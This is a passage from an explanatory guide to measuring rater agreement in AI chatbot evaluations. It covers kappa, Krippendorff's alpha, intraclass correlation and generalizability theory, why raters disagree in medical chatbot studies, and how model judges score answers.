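κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the mostly safe set, this gives 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.1128 = 0.29, as before. This form lets an evaluator count some disagreements as worse than others.

*Weighted kappa* measures agreement between two raters using an ordered scale, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Plain kappa penalises scores of 4 and 5 as heavily as scores of 1 and 5. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the scores, so those disagreements count as 1 and 4. With quadratic weights, it is the squared distance, so they count as 1 and 16.

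The choice of weights can matter a lot. Suppose two raters score 90 answers for clarity from 1 to 3, and each uses every score 30 times. They agree exactly on 54 answers and are one point apart on the other 36. The average observed penalty is 36 ÷ 90 = 0.40 under all three schemes, because no ratings are two points apart. By chance, though, 4/9 of the answers would get ratings one point apart and 2/9 two points apart.

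| Weights | Average penalty expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/9 + 2/9 = 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Linear | 4/9 + 2 × 2/9 = 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 4/9 + 4 × 2/9 = 1.33 | 0.70 |

A paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights leaves out information the reader needs. Quadratic weights suit a scale on which small disagreements are harmless. If the health service releases any answer that scores 2 or more, the difference between 1 and 2 decides whether an answer is released, but quadratic weights would penalize that disagreement only lightly.

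*Fleiss' kappa* extends the calculation to three or more raters who use unordered categories. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If three raters label an answer safe, safe and unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average over all items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. Different items can have different raters, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

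*Krippendorff's alpha* is the most flexible of these coefficients. It uses the disagreement form, 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the average expected by chance. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance between two ratings to suit the data. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numeric scores, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters. It also works when some ratings are missing, because it uses whatever pairs of ratings each item has. It leaves out items with only one rating, since they have no pairs.

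For two raters, unordered labels and no missing data, alpha is closer to Scott's pi, an older coefficient, than to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, calls alpha and kappa equivalent in this case. Scott's pi and alpha calculate chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own share of each label. The results differ when one rater uses a label much more often than the other.

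### Does GDPval need a measure of its own?

Patwardhan and colleagues avoided the standard coefficients because GDPval's scores of 1 (win), 0.5 (tie) and 0 (loss) are ordinal. This objection is reasonable for plain Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, which would treat a tie as no closer to a win than a loss is. It doesn't apply to Krippendorff's alpha, which accepts ordered scores and any number of graders.

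In fact, GDPval's own measure supplies half of the calculation. It is 1 minus the average distance between two graders' scores, so 70.8% agreement means an observed disagreement of 0.292. Only the chance disagreement is missing. For a model that won half its comparisons and lost the other half, two randomly chosen verdicts would differ half the time, so:

α = 1 − 0.292 ÷ 0.50 = 0.42

If 20% of the verdicts were ties and the rest split evenly, chance disagreement would be 0.48 and alpha would be 0.39. These values are illustrative because the 70.8% agreement figure covers models with different win rates. OpenAI could calculate exact values for each model from the graders' verdicts.

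Correcting for chance agreement matters most for weak models. At GPT-4o's win rate, chance agreement without ties is 78%, so graders who agreed on 80% of verdicts would have an alpha of only 0.09.

### The intraclass correlation

For numeric scores, such as an average over several criteria, evaluators often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters.

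A rater's score can differ from another's because the answer is better or worse, because the rater is generally harsh or lenient, or because of everything else, such as a lapse of attention or an unusual reaction to one answer. Call the variances from these sources *V*(item), *V*(rater) and *V*(residual). There are two main versions of the ICC:

- Consistency: *V*(item) ÷ [*V*(item) + *V*(residual)]
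- Absolute agreement: *V*(item) ÷ [*V*(item) + *V*(rater) + *V*(residual)]

Suppose A scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and B scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1. B is always one point harsher, but both rank the answers in the same order. The item variance is 1.67, the rater variance is 0.5 and the residual is 0. Consistency is 1.00, while absolute agreement is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. An ordinary correlation would also be 1.00, which is why James treats correlations as measures of association rather than of reliability in the strict sense.

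Consistency is enough if both raters score every answer and the evaluator only wants a ranking. Absolute agreement is the better choice if the score itself matters. For example, if the health service releases answers that score at least 3, it would release three of these four answers using A's scores but only two using B's. Evaluators also need absolute agreement when different raters score different systems.

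The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can describe either one rater's scores or the mean of several raters' scores. In the usual notation, ICC(2,1) measures the absolute agreement of a single rater drawn from a wider population, and ICC(2,3) measures that of the mean of three raters. ICC(3,1) measures the consistency of a single rater when the raters in the study are the only ones of interest. When each item gets its own random set of raters, ICC(1,1) is appropriate because there is no way to separate a rater's harshness from other noise.

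### How much do extra raters help?

The mean of several ratings is more reliable than one rating because some of the errors cancel out. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the size of the gain. It can be derived in four steps:

1. Treat each rating as the answer's true score plus an error. Let *T* be the variance of the true scores and *E* the variance of the errors. The reliability of one rater is ρ = *T* ÷ (*T* + *E*).
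2. Average the ratings of *k* raters. The true score stays the same, but if the errors are independent, their variance falls to *E* ÷ *k*. Reliability becomes *T* ÷ (*T* + *E*/*k*).
3. Multiply the top and bottom by *k* to get *kT* ÷ (*kT* + *E*).
4. Divide the top and bottom by *T* + *E*. Since *T* ÷ (*T* + *E*) is ρ and *E* ÷ (*T* + *E*) is 1 − ρ, the result is *k*ρ ÷ (*k*ρ + 1 − ρ), or

ρₖ = *k*ρ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

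In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each answer to questions about diabetes. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.272. For the mean of three raters, the formula gives 3 × 0.272 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.816 ÷ 1.544 = 0.528, which differs from the published value of 0.529 only because of rounding.

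Both numbers describe the same ratings, so a paper that reports only the higher one can make its raters seem almost twice as reliable as they are individually. The higher number is appropriate if the evaluator will always use the mean of three ratings, but it would overstate reliability in a later study where one clinician rates each answer.

Each additional rater also improves reliability less than the one before. Starting from 0.272, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 11 raters, and reaching 0.90 would take 25. Even these numbers assume that the raters' errors are independent, and the formula counts any bias that all the raters share as part of the true score.

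Reliability is easier to interpret when converted into points on the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the standard error of measurement as the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). Suppose the mean ratings of many answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and a reliability of 0.529. The standard error is 0.8 × √0.471 = 0.55, so a 95% interval extends about 1.1 points on either side of each score. On a five-point scale, that interval is too wide to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

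### More raters or more items?

Evaluators usually want to compare systems, and they can rank systems reliably without a reliable score for every answer, because errors on individual answers can average out over a long test. *Generalizability theory* extends the ICC to this situation by splitting the variance in scores among systems, items, raters and the interactions between them.

Hard items and harsh raters don't affect a ranking if every system has the same ones. The interactions cause the trouble:

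- **System by item:** a system does unusually well or badly on particular questions.
- **System by rater:** a rater favours a particular system, perhaps because of its style.
- **Everything else:** this includes the three-way interaction and random noise, which an evaluator can't separate without repeated ratings.

With *n*ᵢ items and *n*ᵣ raters, the generalizability coefficient is

*G* = *V*(system) ÷ [*V*(system) + *V*(system × item)/*n*ᵢ + *V*(system × rater)/*n*ᵣ + *V*(rest)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ᵣ)]

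An evaluator first runs a G-study, which estimates the variances from a pilot. In a D-study, the evaluator then puts those variances into the formula to predict how different designs would perform.

Suppose the health service is comparing several chatbots on clarity and tone. Its pilot gives the variances in the first four rows of this table, which are invented for illustration. Two raters now score 50 answers from each chatbot, and the service can double the number of ratings.

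| | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| System × item | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| System × rater | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Rest | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *G* with 50 items and 2 raters | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| *G* with 100 items and 2 raters | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| *G* with 50 items and 4 raters | 0.82 | 0.85 |

For clarity ratings under the present design, the three error terms are 0.80/50 = 0.016, 0.01/2 = 0.005 and 0.60/100 = 0.006. They total 0.027, so *G* is 0.10 ÷ 0.127 = 0.79. Most of this error comes from the choice of questions, so the health service should add more questions. For tone, the main source of error is raters' preferences for particular chatbots, so adding raters would help more than adding questions. With only two raters, *G* for tone could not exceed 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.83, however many questions the service added.

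Cost may affect whether to add items or raters. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that items are often cheap because a new answer takes only a call to the model, while human raters are expensive. But if people score every answer, each new item needs ratings too. Recruiting and training two more raters may cost more than giving the existing pair twice as much work.

The formula applies only to rankings. If the health service wants to know whether a chatbot's average clarity score exceeds 4, it also has to count differences in question difficulty and rater harshness as error, because a different set of questions or raters would change the average.

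### Labels, cut-offs and confidence intervals

Papers often translate a coefficient into a word. The usual labels come from J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). A kappa above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect" on their scale. Below that, the labels change every 0.20: "substantial" down to 0.60, then "moderate" down to 0.40, "fair" down to 0.20 and "slight" for smaller positive values. A negative kappa is "poor".

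According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch recognised that these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. The labels give newcomers a rough idea of whether a kappa is high or low, but they cause several problems when used as pass marks.

Kappa depends on prevalence, which is how common each label is in the sample. The two raters in the safe-or-unsafe example agreed on 92 answers in both sets, but their kappa counted as "almost perfect" in one and only "fair" in the other. A team that has to reach a kappa of 0.61 could do so by choosing a more balanced sample, without improving its rubric or training.

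The choice of coefficient can also change the label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same diagnoses. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first is "moderate" and the second "substantial". Vach and Gerke reject applying these labels to AC1 because it is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. ICCs have their own conventions, and James notes that medical and psychological researchers often treat values above 0.75 as strong.

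A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how the ratings will be used. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on that use. A kappa of 0.5 might be adequate for comparing the average tone of two chatbots over a thousand answers, but not for deciding whether one answer is safe to send to a patient. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from replication, which would compare a study's reliability with that achieved by other raters on the same task.

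Even if a cut-off were right, an estimate from a small sample might not show which side of it the raters are on. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), two coders who labelled the same 40 articles had a kappa of 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73. That interval runs from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. Another pair in the same study reached 0.90, and the pooled kappa for all three pairs was 0.74. The pooled figure alone wouldn't show that one pair agreed much less than the others.

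Kappa estimates are more uncertain when the sample is lopsided. Both sets contain 100 answers, but a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.95 for the mixed set's kappa of 0.84, and about −0.07 to 0.65 for the mostly safe set's 0.29. The second estimate depends heavily on the few answers that either rater called unsafe. If B changed one label from "safe" to "unsafe" on an answer that A had already called unsafe, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42, and its description would change from "fair" to "moderate".

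A common way to calculate an interval is the *bootstrap*. A program draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep all the ratings of an answer together, because they are not independent. Guo and colleagues resampled whole responses this way.

Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals. SPSS and other packages had adopted the formula, so evaluators who rely on a software package should check how it calculates the interval.

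### Matching the coefficient to the ratings

The format of the ratings rules out most agreement coefficients, and the number of raters and any missing ratings usually determine which of the remaining ones to use. James recommends different measures for ratings that mark passages of text, because raters may disagree about where an error begins as well as whether there is one.

| Rating format | Raters | Suitable coefficient | What to report with it |
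|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, or unordered labels | The same two for every item | Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement, and agreement on each label if one is rare |
| Pass or fail, or unordered labels | Three or more ratings for every item | Fleiss' kappa | Whether percent agreement counts pairs or whole panels |
| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | The same two for every item | Weighted kappa | The weights |
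| Any of the above, with missing ratings or varying numbers of raters | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha | The distance used |
| Pairwise choice with ties allowed | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha with a tie halfway between the two preferences | The share of wins, losses and ties |
| Numeric scores or averages | Two or more | Intraclass correlation | Consistency or absolute agreement, and one rater or the mean of several |
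| Full rankings | Two at a time | A rank correlation, such as Kendall's tau | That it measures order only |
| Marked passages | Two at a time | F1 for the overlap | Whether partial matches count |
| Scores used to compare systems | Several, all scoring the same items | Generalizability coefficient | The numbers of items and raters, and each source of variance |

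## What does low agreement between raters mean?

An agreement coefficient measures how closely raters agree, but not why they disagree. Two 2026 studies of medical chatbots each found a single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.087 on one dimension. Guo and colleagues found it for the clinical accuracy of answers about diabetes, where the answers may not have differed much. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found it when three psychiatrists rated how well chatbots stated their own limits, because the psychiatrists held different standards. A more varied set of answers might raise agreement in the diabetes study, but probably wouldn't raise it much among the psychiatrists.

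### Five possible causes

| Cause | Pattern in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | Raters contradict their own earlier scores or fail items with known answers | Shorter sessions, attention checks or new raters |
| Ambiguous rubric | Disagreements cluster on one criterion or between two adjacent scores, and raters explain the rule differently | Rewrite the rule or anchor, then train the raters again |
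| Two constructs in one dimension | Different raters' scores follow different neighbouring qualities | Split the dimension |
| Too little spread among the items | Scores differ by little in points, but the coefficient is still low | Add better and worse items, and report the differences in points |
| Real disagreement about what is good | Raters differ in a steady direction, for reasons they can state, even after training | Keep the ratings separate, or decide openly whose standard applies |

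Having raters score the same items twice helps separate carelessness from real disagreement. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked experienced reviewers to score summaries of invented grant proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. Since everyone in a group read the same text, the ICC between the two rounds shows whether the harsher reviewers were still harsher the second time. When both the investigator and the research plan looked risky, the ICC for the investigator score was 0.71, so most of the differences between reviewers lasted. When only the plan looked risky, the ICC for the plan's score was 0.11, so hardly any did. These groups had only 30 and 26 reviewers, and a reviewer whose score changes may be unsure rather than careless.

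If briefly explaining the criteria raises agreement, ambiguity was probably part of the problem. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) found that a brief training video made 75 public health professors more consistent, including those who had reviewed grants before. But differences in interpretation don't always matter. *Peer reviewer topic choice and its impact on interrater reliability* (2022) found that reviewers for Ireland's science funding agency linked different topics to the same criterion, but even strong differences of this kind barely affected reliability in its simulations.

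Written explanations also help researchers separate mistakes from valid differences in interpretation. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes an approach that collects explanations for this purpose in an extra round. For example, a rater who writes "I thought 1 was the best score" has misread the scale, while one who writes "this sounds cold to me" is giving a valid interpretation.

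Correlations between dimensions can reveal when raters interpret a label differently or treat two dimensions as one. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored empathy separately from "boundaries", meaning how well a response made the chatbot's limits clear. The two scores had a correlation of 0.90 for one psychiatrist, 0.40 for another and 0.05 for the third, so at least one of these labels probably meant different things to different raters. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists were scoring one overall impression of risk twice.

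Competent raters can appear unreliable when the items they rate are too similar in quality. An earlier mock review of 25 grant proposals, all of which had won funding, produced a reliability of zero, and other writers cited it as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) analysed scores for the full range of applications to two US reviewing bodies and found reliabilities above 0.6. When the analysis included only the best proposals, a reliability of zero became likely. *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar effect when nine experts rated 60 answers from two chatbots and a set of standard leaflets. The single-rater ICC was 0.93 across all 60 answers but lower within each source, where the scores were close together.

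Evaluators should still check whether the range is restricted before blaming it for low reliability. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* attributes only about 13% of the reduction in reliability to restricted range for job performance ratings that researchers collected on scales with several items, and about 2% for those on one-item scales.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

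Jafari and colleagues provide the clearest example of real disagreement. Their psychiatrists used eight factors to rate 360 responses that four language models wrote to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, but their single-rater ICCs were still low, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295.

One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on boundaries, and later explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague accepted any response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where this colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2, which is too regular a gap to be the result of carelessness.

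A clearer rubric could have closed the gap between the ratings by stating whether a reminder was required. But someone would first have had to decide whether reminders are good for users, which is what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

One of the paper's weaker arguments is that a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries means that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha with squared distances would be about −0.5, even though no rater's scores varied.

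The paper also argues that the strictest psychiatrist had a coherent outlook, seeing the responses as both less helpful and more harmful. It bases this on the psychiatrist's average of more than 4.7 on the two harm factors. However, the paper says in one place that the scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. If 5 was best, this psychiatrist rated the responses as the least harmful.

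### The diabetes counselling study

Guo and colleagues compared a chatbot with doctors who specialise in diabetes. They built 12 cases, each combining an invented patient with a real, anonymous record from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that tracks blood sugar. Six senior UK clinicians each answered 12 questions about each of two cases, giving 144 answers. The chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answered the same questions after receiving a summary of the glucose data and extracts from reference material.

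The same clinicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Three clinicians rated each answer without being told who or what had written it, and nobody rated their own.

| Dimension | Single-rater ICC (95% interval) | Chatbot's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 (0.007–0.159) | 0.56 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 (0.023–0.181) | 0.50 |
| Clarity | 0.214 (0.140–0.292) | 0.71 |
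| Personalisation | 0.219 (0.141–0.290) | 0.87 |
| Actionability | 0.324 (0.245–0.400) | 0.99 |
| Empathy | 0.324 (0.243–0.405) | 1.06 |
| Overall quality | 0.272 (0.193–0.342) | 0.78 |

The clinicians agreed more about empathy than about accuracy, even though accuracy can often be checked and empathy is partly a matter of taste. The intervals for the two don't overlap, so the choice of answers is unlikely to explain the difference. But the intervals come from resampling answers, not clinicians, and a different panel might produce a different order.

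### Why did the clinicians agree least about accuracy?

Restricted range fits the published figures well. The reported means and standard deviations imply a total variance of about 0.77 for accuracy scores and 1.21 for empathy scores. Multiplying each by its ICC gives the part that the raters shared:

| | Shared by raters | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.77 × 0.087 = 0.07 | 0.70 |
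| Empathy | 1.21 × 0.324 = 0.39 | 0.82 |

The clinicians' scores for accuracy contained slightly less rater error than their scores for empathy. Accuracy had lower reliability because its variance between answers was about one-sixth as large. If accuracy had varied as much between answers as empathy did, and its rater error had stayed the same, its ICC would have been 0.39 ÷ (0.39 + 0.70) = 0.36.

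This calculation assumes the standard deviations describe individual ratings, as the whole-number quartiles suggest, but the paper's text says they describe averages of three ratings. If so, the shared differences are about four times smaller for accuracy, rater error is about a fifth larger, and the adjusted ICC is 0.28. Either way, most of the gap between accuracy and empathy disappears.

The shared differences may be small because the answers were about equally accurate or because the clinicians noticed different errors. Determining which would require an independent measure of accuracy.

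Much of the agreement between raters was probably about the difference between the chatbot and the clinicians. Ranking the six dimensions by reliability gives almost the same order as ranking them by the size of the chatbot's lead. When two groups of equal size have means that differ by *d*, that difference contributes (*d*/2)² to the shared variance. For empathy, this is (1.06/2)² = 0.28 of a shared variance of 0.39. For accuracy it is 0.08, as much as the whole estimate of shared variance. The ICC for overall quality also fell from 0.272 for all answers to 0.154 for the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 for the clinicians' alone.

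The raters may also have agreed more on empathy because they shared an expectation that a chatbot would sound warm. They identified the source correctly in 80.7% of ratings, perhaps because the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73. We can't tell from the data whether the agreement reflects such an expectation or a real difference in empathy.

An ambiguous rubric may explain the low agreement, but this is untested. The rubric defined clinical accuracy as correct interpretation of the glucose data and correct use of numbers. Yet 4 of the 12 questions in each case concerned emotions, motivation or devices, where there may have been no numbers to check. Comparing reliability on these questions with reliability on the glucose questions would show whether the definition lowered agreement.

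There is some evidence that the raters applied different clinical standards. Raters could explain any safety concerns they flagged, and 15 of their 23 comments were about whether a patient met the National Health Service's weight criteria for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Guo and colleagues suggest that clinicians trained in different health systems may judge such cases differently. However, these comments explain safety flags, not accuracy scores. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the order, because the same clinicians scored all six dimensions and carelessness would probably have affected them all.

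In other studies, experts agreed about accuracy at least as much as about some other qualities. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a blinded study of advice after back surgery, reported a single-rater ICC of 0.250 for accuracy and 0.154 for relevance, which was the lowest. Jafari and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.204 for both correctness and empathy.

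### When disagreement is worth keeping

*Perspectivism* is the view that differences between raters can be information worth keeping, particularly on subjective or cultural questions. Researchers who label text have traditionally combined several people's labels into one and treated disagreement as noise. *Whose Values?* (2025) applies perspectivism to the values people see in social media posts and argues that no single label for these values is correct for everyone.

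Part of the argument is that real disagreement does not go away with more data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another, even as the researchers collected more ratings. Disagreement can also depend on who the raters are, since people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive. Suppose 80 of 100 patients find the medical chatbot's tone friendly, and most of the 20 who find it patronising are over 70. A majority vote would hide the problem from the health service.

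*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models trained to predict individual raters' labels performed as well as, and sometimes better than, models trained on majority votes.

Perspectivists use their own terms inconsistently. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), "weak perspectivism" may give raters different weights but still produces one label. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), it means keeping every rater's label, while strong perspectivism also uses the disagreement in training and evaluation. A paper that claims to follow weak perspectivism may therefore have published each rater's labels or only the combined ones.

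Keeping every rating also means keeping the mistakes. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) acknowledges that some disagreement comes from raters misunderstanding the guidelines or not paying attention. Evaluators therefore have to check for these causes before treating a minority rating as a legitimate perspective.

### Comparing distributions of ratings

Evaluators who keep the disagreement can compare the whole distribution of scores, either between groups of raters or between people and a model. Let *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ be the shares of two groups that give score *i*. Three common measures are:

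- **Manhattan distance:** Σ|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|, the total difference in shares.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence:** Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), which gives a heavy penalty when scores that are common in the first group are rare in the second.
- **Earth Mover's Distance:** the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that such measures capture different properties. For example, suppose 60% of patients under 40 give the chatbot's tone a 5 and the other 40% give it a 4. Two older groups compare with them as follows:

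| Group | Ratings | Manhattan distance | Earth Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 to 69 | 60% give 5, 40% give 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Aged 70 and over | 60% give 5, 40% give 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The two older groups are the same Manhattan distance from the youngest, although many of the oldest patients gave the lowest possible score. Earth Mover's Distance distinguishes the two groups because it uses the order of the scale. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the youngest group is infinite for both because nobody in either older group gave a 4. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small amount to every share.

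These comparisons need many raters. With ten raters, an observed share of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/10), or about 15 percentage points. A panel of three can show that people disagree, but it is too small to show how their judgements are distributed.

### Errors that have a right answer

Preserving disagreement makes less sense when someone can look up the answer. If one of five raters points out a drug interaction, reporting that "80% of raters found the advice safe" presents a checkable fact as an opinion. The adjudicator should consult a drug reference instead. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* also gives the example of incorrect legal citations, and treats substantial disagreement about such errors as a warning that calls for expert review and outside verification. Withholding a safe answer for a day while someone checks it usually does less harm than releasing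 a dangerous one.

Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of adjudication because it assumes that discussion can reveal a correct answer. They argue that it would create a false consensus by forcing one psychiatrist to give up a defensible standard. This objection is strong when nothing outside the raters' own views could settle the matter, but it doesn't apply to a drug interaction.

A question can be critical to safety even if its answer can't be verified. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from their average by 0.598 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 points on responses that risked punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

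Splitting the dimension can help. An adjudicator can check whether a response to a suicidal user gives a working crisis-line number. Psychiatrists may reasonably differ on how firmly the response should push the user to call, which is a clinical judgement, so those ratings are worth keeping separate. The chatbot's operator still has to choose a policy. Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or human review when experts diverge, and *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes a similar recommendation for contested high-stakes cases.

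### What averaging can't settle

Adding raters makes a mean score steadier, as the Spearman–Brown formula describes, but it does not make the raters agree on what the dimension means. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a response 4 for boundaries and the other half would give it 2. With 100 psychiatrists, the mean would be about 3 with a standard error of only 0.1, even though none of them would give the response a 3.

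The mean also depends on whom the evaluator recruits. If 70% of the panel held the stricter standard, the score would fall to 2.6 without any change in the chatbot. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. They suggest that experts state their clinical approach before rating, so evaluators can report the ratings separately for each approach.

A high reliability figure for averaged scores can hide such differences. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.888 for the consistency of its reviewers' averaged scores. Absolute agreement, which is also lowered by differences in how harshly reviewers score, was below 0.667, the minimum that Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions.

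Average scores can still support a comparison between systems. The clinicians in the diabetes study scored the chatbot's answers 0.56 points higher for accuracy, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.66, even though their scores for single answers were unreliable. This is good evidence that the panel considered the chatbot's answers more accurate, but not that the panel was right.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share, and such an error can even raise agreement. Five lay raters who all miss the ibuprofen interaction agree perfectly that a dangerous answer is safe. Training can have the same effect if it teaches everyone the same mistake. Sattler and colleagues checked for this by comparing the professors' scores with the correct points on the scale as well as with one another, and found that the video improved both accuracy and agreement.

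In a study like the diabetes one, evaluators could plant answers with known errors. If every clinician caught the errors, the low agreement on accuracy probably came from a lack of variety in the original answers. If different clinicians caught different errors, the panel would need more raters or a checklist. If all the clinicians missed the same error, they would agree perfectly on that answer, and the evaluators would know about the miss only because they had planted the error.

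## When can a model judge stand in for human raters?

Clinicians can read a few hundred of the chatbot's answers, but not all ten thousand. A model judge can score them all, so the health service needs to know when the judge's scores are close enough to the clinicians' to use instead.

### How a model judge produces a score

The evaluator writes a prompt that contains the user's question, the system's answer, the rubric and instructions for formatting the reply. The model returns a score and usually a short reason, and a program extracts the score.

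*DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to judge AI-generated short video dramas. It uses one template for every dimension, with slots for the meaning of each score from 1 to 5, a list of permitted defect labels, the original script and measurements from other programs. For any score below 5, the judge must name a specific, checkable defect. The prompt also forbids vague caution, such as taking off a point because full marks are unusual. On some dimensions, the judge can zoom in on an image or extract a video frame before answering.

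In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, the judge makes many small decisions instead of giving one rating. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave them points, positive for good content and negative for errors. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible positive points (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*). Suppose the ibuprofen question has three criteria: warning against the combination (7 points), suggesting a pharmacist (3 points) and recommending a dose of ibuprofen anyway (−5 points). An answer that gives the warning and then recommends a dose scores (7 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

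An evaluator can also average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge model assigns to it. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the expected score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. Shi and colleagues do this with a second judge, which they trained on human ratings.

Because a judge may change its verdict between runs, some evaluators run it several times and take the majority or the average. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide three times whether a chatbot had shown a particular behaviour in each of 240 conversations. All three verdicts matched in 82.5% of the conversations. In the other 17.5%, one run differed from the other two, so taking the majority would change only about 6% of single-run verdicts (17.5% ÷ 3).

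### Testing the experts, then the judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* applies its two tests to AI-written news responses. Senior experts first turned their reasoning into written standards. In the first test, two other experts applied the standards separately, and their agreement had to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. In the second, the researchers compared the judge's labels with the experts', after a senior expert had settled any disagreements.

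The researchers adjusted the judge on one set of labelled responses and tested it on another. This matters because a team that keeps rewording a prompt until it matches a few hundred labels may fit the quirks of those responses. The researchers also kept the standards fixed while adjusting the judge, so they could not raise agreement by making the question easier.

| Label | Alpha between experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1 against the settled labels |
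|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutral response | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |

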